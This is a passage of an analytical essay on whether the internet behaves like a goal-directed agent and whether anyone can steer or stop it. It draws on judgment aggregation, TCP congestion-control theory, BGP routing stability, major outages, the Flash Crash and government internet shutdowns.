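Voting on each question is the obvious procedure, but List and Pettit (2002) explain in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* why it can go wrong even when every voter is perfectly rational. Their first example, from legal scholars, is a court of three judges. A defendant is legally liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
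|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge's answers are consistent, the majority's answers are inconsistent, because the court accepts both conditions for liability but denies that the defendant is liable. This happens because a different pair of judges accepts each condition, and only Judge 3 accepts both.

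In a second, more extreme example, three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. Two of the three think the danger is serious, two think the guard would work, and two think they could bear the loss of pay. But each employee rejects one of these claims, so all three vote against the guard.

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a group has at least two members and has to judge two separate propositions and their combination. They asked for a procedure that always gives the group a full set of consistent judgements, including whatever follows from them, and that also does three apparently modest things:

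- It works for any combination of rational opinions that the members might hold.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It treats all the propositions alike, so that the group's view of each one depends only on what the members think about that one.

No such procedure exists, so a group that wants to be consistent has to give up one of these features. For instance, a court can vote only on the contract and the breach and deduce the verdict from those votes, but it will then find the defendant liable even though two of its three judges disagree.

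Another solution is to limit the opinions that members may hold. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that majority voting is consistent if the members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. If Judge 2 had answered no to everything, the order 3, 1, 2 would meet this condition. The majority would then accept the contract but reject the breach and the liability, as Judge 1, in the middle, does.

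Internet users decide what is popular one question at a time, although nobody asks them to vote on connected propositions. Suppose the members of a large forum vote up a post that calls for lower taxes, another that calls for more defence spending and a third that opposes cuts to anything else. A political party that adopted all three positions would have to explain how it would pay for them. On the forum, the three posts can stay at the top of the page indefinitely because nobody has to carry them out.

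Inconsistency alone doesn't rule out agency, since humans are agents and are often inconsistent. It matters more whether a group has a way to notice contradictions and a reason to remove them. Wikipedia's editors have both. When two sentences in an article conflict, they argue about it and usually delete or correct one of them. It is therefore reasonable to call the editors a group agent that aims to write an encyclopaedia. But the wider network also includes Wikipedia's critics and websites that copy its old mistakes, and no procedure reconciles them all.

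### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a much more permissive standard. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance calculates from physical laws, as an engineer does to predict when a bridge will collapse. Someone who takes the design stance assumes the thing will work as its maker intended, as most people do with an alarm clock. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want, and predicts it will act accordingly.

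The intentional stance is by far the best way to predict a good chess program. Nobody could work out its next move from the currents in its chips, and even its programmers would be slow to work it out from the code. But a strong player can often guess the move by assuming that the program wants to win and can see the threats on the board. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and goals if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and that there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

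Dennett attributes goals to something only when doing so helps predict behaviour that is hard to predict otherwise, so not everything qualifies. A lectern could be said to want to stay in the middle of the room and to believe that it is already there, but this description predicts nothing about the lectern that people didn't already know.

Claims about what the internet wants often fail this requirement. In the 1990s, the activist John Gilmore said that the net treats censorship as damage and routes around it. If so, when a government bans a document, copies should appear on servers abroad, and they often do. But anyone who knows that some people want to read the document and that it is easy to copy would predict the same thing. They would also better predict the exceptions, such as when a government filters foreign websites so thoroughly that most of its citizens don't see the copies.

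The intentional stance might still work for a smaller part of the network or a simpler goal. Dennett's standard would allow this if someone could name a goal that could be used to predict behavior well.

### Measures that take the goal for granted

A formal measure of intelligence might seem a more objective way to settle the matter. The best known comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They picture an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent performs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's score is:

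Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, described by the action it takes after any possible history, and μ is an environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. An expected reward of 0.8 adds 0.2 to the agent's score if the environment's program is 2 bits long, but only about 0.0002 if it is 12 bits long.

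The measure is hard to apply even to an ordinary program. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that it is only asymptotically computable, so a computer can keep getting closer to the exact score but can't finish calculating it. The weights are also controversial. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions made across many environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, to justify giving simpler environments more weight.

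Nobody has specified the internet's actions, observations and rewards. A chess program's actions are its legal moves, its observations are its opponent's moves, and its reward could be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The internet's actions might be the packets that routers forward, the pages that servers send or the purchases that people make. If its users are part of the system, it isn't clear what counts as an observation from outside. How well the internet scored would depend largely on the choice of reward, since a network that scored well on delivering packets might score badly on leaving its users with true beliefs.

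Even a complete specification wouldn't show that the internet had goals, because in this framework the environment supplies the reward. The measure could show how well the internet would pursue a goal that a researcher chose for it, but the premise requires the internet to have a goal of its own already.

### How senders share a link

Mathematicians have worked out an exact objective for only one candidate, the packet network. It concerns congestion control, which usually follows the rules of TCP, the protocol most programs use to send data reliably. In classic TCP, a sender speeds up a little each time its packets arrive safely and cuts its rate by about half when one is lost.

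The engineer Van Jacobson designed this kind of congestion control in 1988, after a series of collapses made the early internet almost unusable. He cited earlier work by mathematicians, including Frank Kelly of Cambridge. According to *Design and optimization of communication networks*, a case study for the UK's national assessment of university research (REF), this citation first prompted Frank Kelly to ask whether the internet's algorithms could be understood as solving a large optimisation problem. The rules were therefore in use before Frank Kelly had identified an objective for them.

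The problem is to choose a sending rate for each sender. Let x(s) be the rate of sender s, and let U(s) be a utility function, a formula for how much that sender benefits from a given rate. The aim is to:

maximise Σ U(s)(x(s))

subject to one condition for each link, which is that the rates of all the senders using it add up to no more than its capacity.

The smallest interesting case has two links in a row, each with a capacity of 1. A long flow crosses both links, and each link also carries a short flow of its own. Suppose each sender's utility is the natural logarithm of its rate, so doubling a slow rate is worth as much as doubling a fast one.

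If the long flow has a rate of x, each short flow can use whatever is left on its link, which is 1 − x. Leaving capacity unused would only reduce the total, so the problem is to maximise:

ln x + 2 ln(1 − x)

The total is greatest where its slope is zero, so 1/x = 2/(1 − x) and x = 1/3. The long flow gets 1/3 of each link and each short flow gets 2/3. The table compares this with two other ways of sharing the links.

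| Way of sharing | Long flow | Each short flow | Total data rate | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total data rate | 0 | 1 | 2 | Minus infinity |
| Equal rates | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | −2.08 |
| Largest sum of logarithmic utilities | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 | −1.91 |

The solution is a compromise between carrying the most data and giving every flow the same rate. The links would carry the most data if the long flow were shut out, because it uses capacity on two links and each short flow uses capacity on only one. Equal rates would favor the long flow at the short flows' expense. Mathematicians call the compromise proportionally fair, because switching to any other split would never produce total percentage gains larger than the total percentage losses.

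No computer has to solve this whole problem. *Optimization Flow Control—I* (Low and Lapsley, 1999) describes a version in which each link sets a price, and each sender chooses the rate that maximizes its utility minus that rate times the total price of the links it uses. With logarithmic utility, the best rate is 1 divided by the total price.

Suppose both links start with a price of 1. The long flow's total price is 2, so it sends at a rate of 1/2, while each short flow's is 1, so it sends at a rate of 1. This puts 1.5 on each link, which is more than its capacity, so each link raises its price. If the price reaches 2, the rates fall to 1/4 and 1/2, leaving a quarter of each link empty, so the price comes down again. It settles at 1.5, where the long flow has a total price of 3 and sends at 1/3, and each short flow has a total price of 1.5 and sends at 2/3. Each link only has to measure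 its own traffic, and each sender only has to receive its own total price.

On the real internet, delayed or missing packets serve as prices, and no money changes hands. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, proved that senders settle at a proportionally fair optimum when they follow generalised, local versions of the rule of speeding up gradually and slowing down sharply. Low (2003), in *A duality model of TCP and queue management algorithms*, extended the interpretation to several versions of TCP and to the methods routers use to manage queues of packets. In his account, the senders' rules adjust the rates, the routers' rules adjust the congestion signals, and together they maximise total utility within the capacity of the links.

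### An objective that nothing represents

This is the best evidence that the packet network has a goal. Under the intentional stance, one could say that the network wants to maximise the sum of its senders' utilities. This description is useful because it predicts the rates in the example without tracking packets, and how they would change if an engineer doubled the capacity of a link. Frank Kelly said in a lecture, *Modelling communication networks, present and future*, that large networks cope with failures and changing demand so well that they appear in many respects to be "coherent, almost intelligent, organisms". His *Mathematical Modelling of the Internet* (2001) has a nearly identical sentence that calls them "coherent, self-regulating systems", which is a safer description.

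Mathematically, a certain quantity rises as the senders adjust their rates and stops rising when they reach the optimum. Kelly and his co-authors call it "the network's implicit objective function". A marble in a bowl also has an implicit objective, since it rolls until it is as low as it can get. This is a good way to predict where the marble will stop, but the marble doesn't represent the bottom of the bowl or prefer it to the rim.

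Unlike a marble, the network has parts that register things about their surroundings. A queue in a router grows when a link is overloaded, so its length is arguably a simple representation of congestion there. A sender responds to lost packets much as a thermostat responds to cold. But no component's state depends on the sum of everyone's utilities, and no component acts to raise that sum, so the network is more like a large building with a thermostat in every room than a single agent with one plan. If its camera wrongly showed that a cylinder had fallen, List and Pettit's robot would try to pick it up. A similar error about total utility can't occur in the packet network, because no part of it keeps an estimate of that total.

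The objective also depends on details that nobody chose as a goal. *Control of communication networks* (2008) gives the utility function for Reno, a widely used version of TCP, as −1/(T²x), where T is the round-trip time for a packet and its acknowledgement. If all three senders in the example used Reno with the same round-trip time, the long flow would get about 0.41 of each link instead of 1/3. If its round trip took twice as long as the others', it would get only 0.26. The network's supposed goal would therefore put a sender with a longer cable at a disadvantage. It would also change if the three senders installed a different version of TCP.

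The theory also simplifies the real network. In the mailing-list discussion *link between Kelly's control and TCP's AIMD*, Reed (2005) objected that optimising a theoretical model matters only to the extent that the world resembles the model. He added that users' demands are diverse and unpredictable, and that nobody designed TCP or the internet to make the fullest use of the wires. David Reed had worked on the internet's early design, so he was well placed to say what its designers wanted. His point about their intentions counts against treating the objective as something built into the network on purpose, but it doesn't refute Kelly's claim, which is about what the rules achieve.

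The models also usually assume fixed routes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Cross-Layer Optimization in TCP/IP networks*, let routes change in response to the same congestion prices as the rates. They found that rates and routes jointly maximise total utility if they reach an equilibrium, but an equilibrium may not exist, and one that does exist can be unstable. Routing between companies' networks is even further from optimising anything, because the companies choose routes for commercial reasons.

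### Three companies that never agree on a route

Telecommunications companies, universities and other organisations run the thousands of networks that make up the internet. These organisations use a shared protocol, BGP, to tell their neighbours which destinations they can reach and by what path. An organisation that learns of several paths to a destination picks one according to its own ranking, which may depend on price, contracts or politics as well as distance.

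In *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (2002), Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong argue that this process searches for a stable set of paths, in which every organisation has the best path available to it given what its neighbours are using. Such a set need not be the best one for the whole network, and it may not exist.

*Stable Policy Routing with Provider Independence* (Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan, 2005) gives a small example based on work by Griffin and others. Three companies each have a direct link to the same destination, but each would rather send its traffic through one of the others: Company 1 through Company 3, Company 3 through Company 2, and Company 2 through Company 1. None of them allows a path through both of the others.

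| Stage | Company 1 | Company 2 | Company 3 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–0 | 2–1–0 | 3–0 | Company 1 switches to 1–3–0, which cuts off Company 2's path, so Company 2 goes direct. |
| B | 1–3–0 | 2–0 | 3–0 | Company 3 switches to 3–2–0, which cuts off Company 1's path, so Company 1 goes direct. |
| C | 1–0 | 2–0 | 3–2–0 | Company 2 switches to 2–1–0, which cuts off Company 3's path, so Company 3 goes direct. |

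After stage C, the companies are back at stage A, and the cycle repeats forever. Starting somewhere else wouldn't prevent this, because no arrangement is stable. In a stable arrangement, a company would use its preferred neighbour's link exactly when that neighbour was going direct, so direct and indirect paths would have to alternate around the circle, which is impossible with three companies.

When two companies each prefer to go through the other, their routes can alternate, but they can also settle with Company 1 going through Company 2 or the reverse. Which of these stable outcomes occurs depends on accidents of timing. *BGP Wedgies* (Griffin and Huston, 2004) describes configurations of this sort in which the network can get stuck in a stable state that the engineers didn't intend.

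Each of the three companies ranks the arrangements consistently, just as each judge in List and Pettit's court had consistent opinions, but the network they form has no consistent preference. It leaves arrangement A for B, B for C and C for A, so there is no one arrangement that it wants. Someone who believes the network has goals could say that it wants to keep changing, but this would be like saying that the lectern wants to stay where it is.

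The example shows that such conflicts are possible, but there is much less evidence that they happen in practice. Griffin and his co-authors wrote in 2002 that nobody knew whether they had caused any of the instability that engineers had observed. They also proved that detecting these conflicts in advance can be extremely hard. Deciding whether a stable set of paths exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large network, although a proposed solution is easy to check.

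### Why routing usually settles down

In practice, business relationships prevent most of these conflicts. Many organisations pay a larger one, their provider, to connect them to the rest of the internet. Others are peers, which exchange their customers' traffic for free. Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, proved that routing always settles if three conditions hold:

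1. No chain of payments goes in a circle. An organisation can't be the provider of its own provider, whether directly or through others.
2. Every organisation prefers a path through one of its customers to a path through a peer or provider.
3. An organisation tells its customers about every path it uses, but tells its peers and providers only about its own addresses and its customers' addresses.

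The result holds whatever paths the organisations start with, even if a link fails. The organisations don't have to coordinate or reveal their rankings to a central authority.

These conditions rule out the endless cycle among the three companies. Suppose the destination is a customer of all three. Company 1 could then prefer the path through Company 3 only if Company 3 was also its customer. By the same reasoning, Company 2 would have to be a customer of Company 3, and Company 1 a customer of Company 2. The companies would then be paying each other in a circle, which the first condition forbids. At least one company must therefore prefer its direct link. If Company 3 does, Company 1 goes through Company 3, Company 2 goes direct, and no company has a reason to switch.

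Gao and Rexford point out that providers have a financial reason to follow the second condition, because they don't have to pay their customers to carry traffic. They suggest this may explain why endless cycles had not occurred. Like List's condition for consistent voting, the solution limits what the members may prefer. Members mostly accept this limit because it suits them, not because the network imposes it, and some contracts don't fit it. Feamster and his colleagues found that if organisations were free to rank and hide paths as they liked, guaranteeing stability would essentially require them all to prefer shorter paths.

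Their report also describes a real case that counts against the idea that the internet wants to keep its users connected. In 2001, a provider called PSINet ended its agreement to exchange traffic with another, AboveNet, and AboveNet could no longer reach PSINet's customers. The routers did not reroute the traffic automatically, so AboveNet had to buy a connection from a third company, Verio, which already exchanged traffic with PSINet. The companies' contracts and interests would have been a better basis for predicting these events than the network's supposed desire for connection.

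### Engagement and profit

The most plausible goals on the internet are commercial. Many people feel that the whole system is trying to hold their attention, and parts of it are. A video platform's recommendation software, for example, may rank videos by each person's predicted watching time. The aim of increasing that time appears in both the software and the managers' targets, unlike the sum of utilities in congestion control. A company with such a system can easily meet List and Pettit's three conditions.

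But a recommendation system's goal belongs to the company that runs it. In 2012, YouTube changed its recommendations to favour the time people spent watching over the number of videos they clicked on. The software's target changed because YouTube's managers chose a new one, and other companies' software was unaffected. A goal can be someone's own even if it came from elsewhere, as hunger came from evolution. But a model that adopts a new goal whenever its owner retrains it is a poor example of a system with goals of its own, even if it pursues them in ways that surprise the owner.

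Even if all the large companies seek engagement, the network as a whole may not have that goal, because companies' goals often don't add up to a single objective. Local rules do add up to one in congestion control, but Kelly and his colleagues had to prove it. Suppose two apps compete for the same people's time, and each company can send its users a few notifications a day or a great many. The invented figures below are the minutes a typical person spends on each app.

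| | App B sends few | App B sends many |
|---|---|---|
| App A sends few | A gets 60, B gets 60 | A gets 20, B gets 80 |
| App A sends many | A gets 80, B gets 20 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

Each of the two companies gets more of people's time by sending many notifications, whatever the other does. But if both send many, annoyed users spend 80 minutes a day on the two apps, instead of the 120 they would spend if both sent few. Total engagement falls by a third, even though each company sensibly pursues its own. Someone who assumed that the network was maximising total engagement would wrongly predict few notifications.

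It is also hard to call profit the internet's goal, because firms online often profit at each other's expense. A shop's spending on online advertising is income for the platform, and a new app often makes its money by taking customers from an old one. Firms trying to maximise their joint profit would form a cartel, which is illegal in most countries, whereas most firms online compete with each other.

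The strongest reply is that competition selects for companies that hold people's attention, whatever their managers want, because websites that nobody visits tend to run out of money. Over time, the network fills up with services designed to hold attention. This tendency is real and can do harm that nobody intends, though there are exceptions such as Wikipedia, which carries no advertising and has lasted since 2001. But the tendency isn't a goal, because it doesn't involve planning around obstacles. If a government banned videos that play automatically, some companies would comply, some would look for loopholes and some would gain from their rivals' losses.

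If several of them formed an association to fight the ban, the association could well be a group agent, since it would have an aim, a budget and people authorised to act for it. But it would be one of many such agents using the network, and the campaigners who had asked for the ban would be using it too.

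## Whether anyone controls it, and whether it evolves by itself

A network without goals could still be beyond control, as a flood is. People who say that no one controls the internet may mean any of four things:

1. No one designed the outcome.
2. No one can predict it.
3. No one can steer it.
4. No one can stop it.

Whether people designed something, can predict it, can steer it and can stop it are separate questions. The organisers of a lottery design the draw and can call it off, but they can't predict the numbers. Scientists can often predict hours ahead when a tsunami will reach a distant coast, but they can't stop it. Nobody designed the English language as a whole, but Noah Webster's books changed how Americans spell "colour". People who worry about superintelligence mainly worry that nobody could steer or stop it. The internet often does things that nobody designed or foresaw, but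 that is only weak evidence about whether people can change or end them.

### Choke points

Packet routing has no central planner, but most online services rely on a few components whose owners can stop or steer a large part of the network. This weakens the argument that the internet is unstoppable because it has no centre.

One of these is naming. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. At the top of the system, root servers list the servers responsible for each ending, such as .com or .fr. Twelve organisations run the root servers from many hundreds of sites, and a non-profit body called ICANN coordinates the contents of the list. If ICANN deleted an ending, names that used it would gradually stop working as stored copies expired. In 2022 the Ukrainian government asked ICANN to delete Russia's .ru, but ICANN refused, saying it had no authority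 to impose sanctions. If ICANN had agreed, network operators who objected could have switched to a different list.

Many firms use cloud hosting, renting computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google instead of owning them, so a fault at one of these companies can stop services whose users don't know they depend on it. Content delivery companies such as Cloudflare keep copies of websites close to their visitors and filter out attacks. Visitors connect to Cloudflare first, so if it fails, they may be unable to reach a website whose own servers are working.

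Undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents. Countries with many cables can usually lose one without much trouble, but Tonga had only one international cable when a volcanic eruption broke it in January 2022. Repairs took about five weeks.

Concentration often makes sense for each customer. Suppose an online shop needs ten services, each of which works 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten work at once about 99% of the time, and the shop is down for about 87 hours a year. If all ten run on one cloud and fail only when that cloud does, the shop is down for less than 9 hours. But every other shop on that cloud is down during the same hours, so the owners have together created a choke point that none of them intended.

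### Three outages

Three recent failures show how much depends on such companies. The companies reported most of the details themselves, and outsiders can't fully check them, though the companies did admit to embarrassing mistakes.

| Company and date | Cause | Scale | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | A rule that needed a missing input | 8.5 million Windows devices | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, about ten days for nearly all machines to return |
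| Amazon, 19–20 October 2025 | Two programs that updated the same address record | One region, plus some services elsewhere that relied on it | About 14.5 hours |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A file that exceeded a size limit | Most of the company's core traffic | About 3 hours, and nearly 6 until full recovery |

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent new rules for spotting attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of rule was defined as having 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Tests missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value for that input, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read a value that didn't exist.

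CrowdStrike released the faulty update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The failure grounded flights, took broadcasters off air and cut customers off from banking and healthcare, as Insurance Journal (2024) reported. Yet Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected less than 1% of Windows machines, and attributed the wide impact to the number of CrowdStrike customers that run critical services.

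Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but didn't repair those that had crashed. CrowdStrike had sent the file to everyone at once. If it had first tried the file on 1% of the machines that later crashed and waited for the result, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

Amazon's failure began in software meant to make its cloud more reliable. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* region describes a program that regularly writes plans for directing traffic to DynamoDB, a database that many other services use. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, carry out these plans by updating DNS records.

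Suppose one Enactor checks that plan 100 is newer than the last one applied, starts to apply it, and is badly delayed. Another Enactor applies plan 150 and begins to delete old plans. The first Enactor, relying on its outdated check, then writes plan 100 over plan 150. The second deletes plan 100 for being too old, which leaves the database with no address. Amazon reported this sequence, though the plan numbers here are invented. The automatic system could not repair the record, so engineers repaired it by hand.

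The database came back in less than three hours, but the failure had already spread. Another program had lost its temporary registrations with the physical servers it managed. It had so many to renew that they expired before it could finish, and each failed attempt added to the queue. Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for this, so they restricted new work and restarted machines. Later, automatic health checks wrongly removed working equipment from service, and engineers turned off the automatic response. heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

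Cloudflare (2025) explains that its outage began after a change to database permissions put duplicate entries in a file used to detect automated visitors. The file usually had about 60 entries, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200, and the software crashed. The system produced a new version of the file every five minutes, and each could be good or bad because for a while only part of the database had the change. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, also went down.

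These outages fit the definition of weak emergence, because nobody designed or predicted them but engineers could explain each one afterwards from the rules that the parts followed. They are poor evidence that people cannot steer or stop such systems, because in every case employees of the company that caused the problem stopped it from spreading. Amazon disabled the faulty DNS automation worldwide until it could fix it, and Cloudflare planned more "global kill switches", which let staff turn off a feature everywhere at once. These measures don't guarantee safety. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, according to the monitoring company ThousandEyes.

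### Robust yet fragile

In a well-known paper in *Nature* in 2000, the physicists Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási studied networks in which a few nodes have a great many links and most have only a few. They found that such networks survive random failures well but fall apart quickly if someone removes the most connected nodes. They reported the same pattern in maps of the internet and the web.

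Suppose, as an extreme case, that 100 computers each connect only to one hub. If one of the 101 machines fails at random, there is a 99% chance that it is not the hub and the remaining machines can still communicate. But an attacker who removes the hub disconnects all of them. If the 100 computers formed a ring instead, no single failure would separate the others, and no machine would be an especially good target.

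John Doyle and colleagues argued in 2005 that this picture was wrong for the internet's routers. A router can handle only so much data, so its owner has to choose between many slow links and a few fast ones. For example, a router that handles 100 gigabits per second could serve 1,000 homes at 0.1 gigabits each or join four long-distance links at 25 gigabits each. The most connected routers therefore tend to be near the edge, where they gather traffic from customers. Destroying one cuts off those customers but leaves the rest of the network working. The fast routers in the middle have fewer links, and engineers usually provide other routes around them.

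Doyle and colleagues showed that two networks can have the same distribution of links per node and still differ greatly in how they carry traffic and respond to damage, so counting links is not enough to find a network's weak points. They thought the more serious weakness was in the internet's protocols, which cope well with broken equipment but less well with working equipment that sends out false information.

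In 2008, Pakistan Telecom accidentally cut off much of the world's access to YouTube for about two hours. Pakistan's government had ordered internet providers to block the site, and Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing a false route to some of YouTube's addresses. The announcement was meant to work only inside the country, but a provider in Hong Kong passed it on. Networks around the world then began sending YouTube's traffic to Pakistan, even though every router involved was working as designed.

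The three recent outages fit this account better than the picture of an attacker destroying hubs. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare efficiently distributed bad files to machines set up to accept them. But Albert, Jeong and Barabási's warning about hubs is still useful for services, because a cloud company doesn't have a router's limits. It can add machines to serve millions of customers, and those machines may all depend on the same program.

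### The Flash Crash

Each of the outages started inside one company. On 6 May 2010, by contrast, trading programs belonging to many firms together produced a stock market crash, though most of the programs were doing what their owners wanted. The programs traded largely over private links rather than the public internet, but the crash is one of the best-documented cases of unplanned behaviour in a network of machines and firms.

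That afternoon, American share prices fell suddenly, and at its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day. Prices recovered most of the sudden loss within minutes. Staff of the two main financial regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, gave their explanation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of this size, handled partly by people, had taken five hours, according to *Causes of the May 6th "flash crash"* on the investment blog Practical Stock Investing.

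The rule worked badly because heavy trading does not always mean many willing buyers. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next. If fast trading firms then bought contracts and passed them back and forth among themselves, tripling the volume, the program would aim to sell 2,700, even though no new buyers wanted to keep them.

Mother Jones (2010) quotes the official figures. By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth about $1.9 billion. Investors who wanted to reduce their holdings, including this firm, had together sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while those who wanted to increase theirs had bought only about 50,000.

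At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not complete trades (IFM 2011). Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the E-Mini price stabilised and began to rise. The prices of many individual shares were still unstable, and a few shares sold for a cent or for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

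In slides presented that month, SEC and CFTC (2010) staff dated the start of the rebound to the pause. The timing alone doesn't prove that the pause caused the rebound, because the safeguard starts only after an extreme movement, when prices might have rebounded anyway. But the investment firm's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, and the price still rose. This suggests that the immediate problem was a shortage of buyers, and the five-second pause may have been long enough for some to return.

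The regulators' staff found no market manipulation, but in 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said that this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and placing false orders. How much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

On either account, nobody intended the whole market to fall and recover in minutes, but the exchange had planned how to interrupt a fall. No person could have understood the problem and responded in five seconds, so people had to decide on the rule beforehand and let a machine apply it. Regulators extended this idea in June 2010, when they approved a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

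### How governments shut the network down

Governments often shut down parts of the internet. In *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, a report for the digital rights group Access Now and its partners, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) count at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, compared with 304 in 2024. Their count includes blocks on particular platforms as well as general blackouts, so whole countries went offline far less often than the total suggests. Of the 2025 shutdowns, 75 continued into 2026.

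*Tắt internet toàn quốc gây thiệt hại kinh tế khổng lồ*, an article in the Vietnamese trade magazine Điện tử Ứng dụng, describes several ways a government can cut or restrict internet access. Officials can cut the power to mobile masts, order providers to withdraw the routes to their networks, interfere with DNS or filter out particular apps. When providers withdraw their routes, networks abroad no longer know where to send traffic for that country. Egypt's providers did this within two hours in January 2011 and kept the country offline for five days.

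Iran's government imposed one of the most severe shutdowns on 28 February 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Tehran. By 28 April, according to the same magazine, the country had been cut off for 59 days, with connectivity at about 2% of normal. Iran has built a domestic network so that local banks and public services can work without foreign connections, as many did during the blackout of November 2019. A government can therefore cut most of its citizens off from the world and keep part of its own network running.

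The blackout was still expensive. Iran International's *Iran internet blackout at 48 days, NetBlocks cites $1.8 billion economic hit* (2026) reports an estimate by the monitoring group NetBlocks on 16 April. The $1.8 billion is close to 48 times $37.4 million, the daily cost given for Iran's earlier blackout in Context's *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026). It is therefore better understood as a model's daily figure multiplied by time than as a measurement of business losses, which the war would make difficult to measure. An Iranian chamber of commerce official put the daily cost at $30–40 million, or up to $80 million with indirect effects, according to Al Jazeera's *24 ساعة بلا إنترنت*.

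People look for ways around shutdowns. Uganda's government cut off the internet for 101 hours around its election in January 2026, at a cost of about $16 million. Context reports that as soon as service returned, use of virtual private networks, which help people avoid blocks, rose to more than 20 times its earlier average. Satellite internet can bypass a country's own providers, but governments and armed groups have acted against it too. Rosson and Anthonio count 14 shutdowns of satellite services in 2025, up from four in 2024. The methods they describe in conflicts include seizing terminals and jamming signals.

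A shutdown can also spread further than planned. One imposed by Cameroon's government in 2025 disrupted connections in the neighbouring Central African Republic. A government that can stop communication also can't necessarily control events. The telecommunications company Vodafone said in September 2026 that shutdowns often fail to achieve governments' aims. Vodafone loses business during shutdowns, so it isn't neutral, but the claim is plausible because a blackout can hide a protest from the world without ending it.

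### Who can stop or steer what

A government can stop most internet use in its territory, and a company can turn off its own services. No single party can stop the whole internet. Governments and the largest network operators probably could together, but they would also stop payments, deliveries and hospital systems that their own citizens and customers need. Roads are similar. The police can close any street, but closing every street in a city for a month would leave people without food, even though the roads don't control the city.

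Steering the internet is also possible, but slower and less reliable. Since 2018 Google's browser, Chrome, has marked websites without encryption as "not secure", which gave their owners a strong reason to add it. Change can take decades when there is no such choke point. In the 1990s engineers agreed on IPv6, a new address system, because the old one has only about 4.3 billion addresses. More than 25 years later, only about half of Google's users connect through it. Adoption is slow because thousands of organisations have to upgrade, and many have little reason to hurry.

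The answer therefore depends on which part of the internet people mean:

| Claim | Packet network | One company's linked services | Human-machine network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one designed the outcome | Partly true, since engineers designed the rules but not every result | True mainly of failures | True |
| No one can predict it | True of many failures, but not of daily traffic | True of many failures | True in detail |
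| No one can steer it | False, but change is slow | False | False, though no one can steer all of it |
| No one can stop it | False within a country | False | False for parts, true of the whole for any single party |

Schneider's claim is more careful and covers only one possible part of the network, a system that forms out of competing companies' AI services, which she calls a hybrid megasystem. She argues that no single company or government has the capacity or authority to control it. Each company's safety measures cover only its own products, and two products that are safe separately may be unsafe together. The Flash Crash supports this, since no trading firm could have prevented it by checking only its own program.

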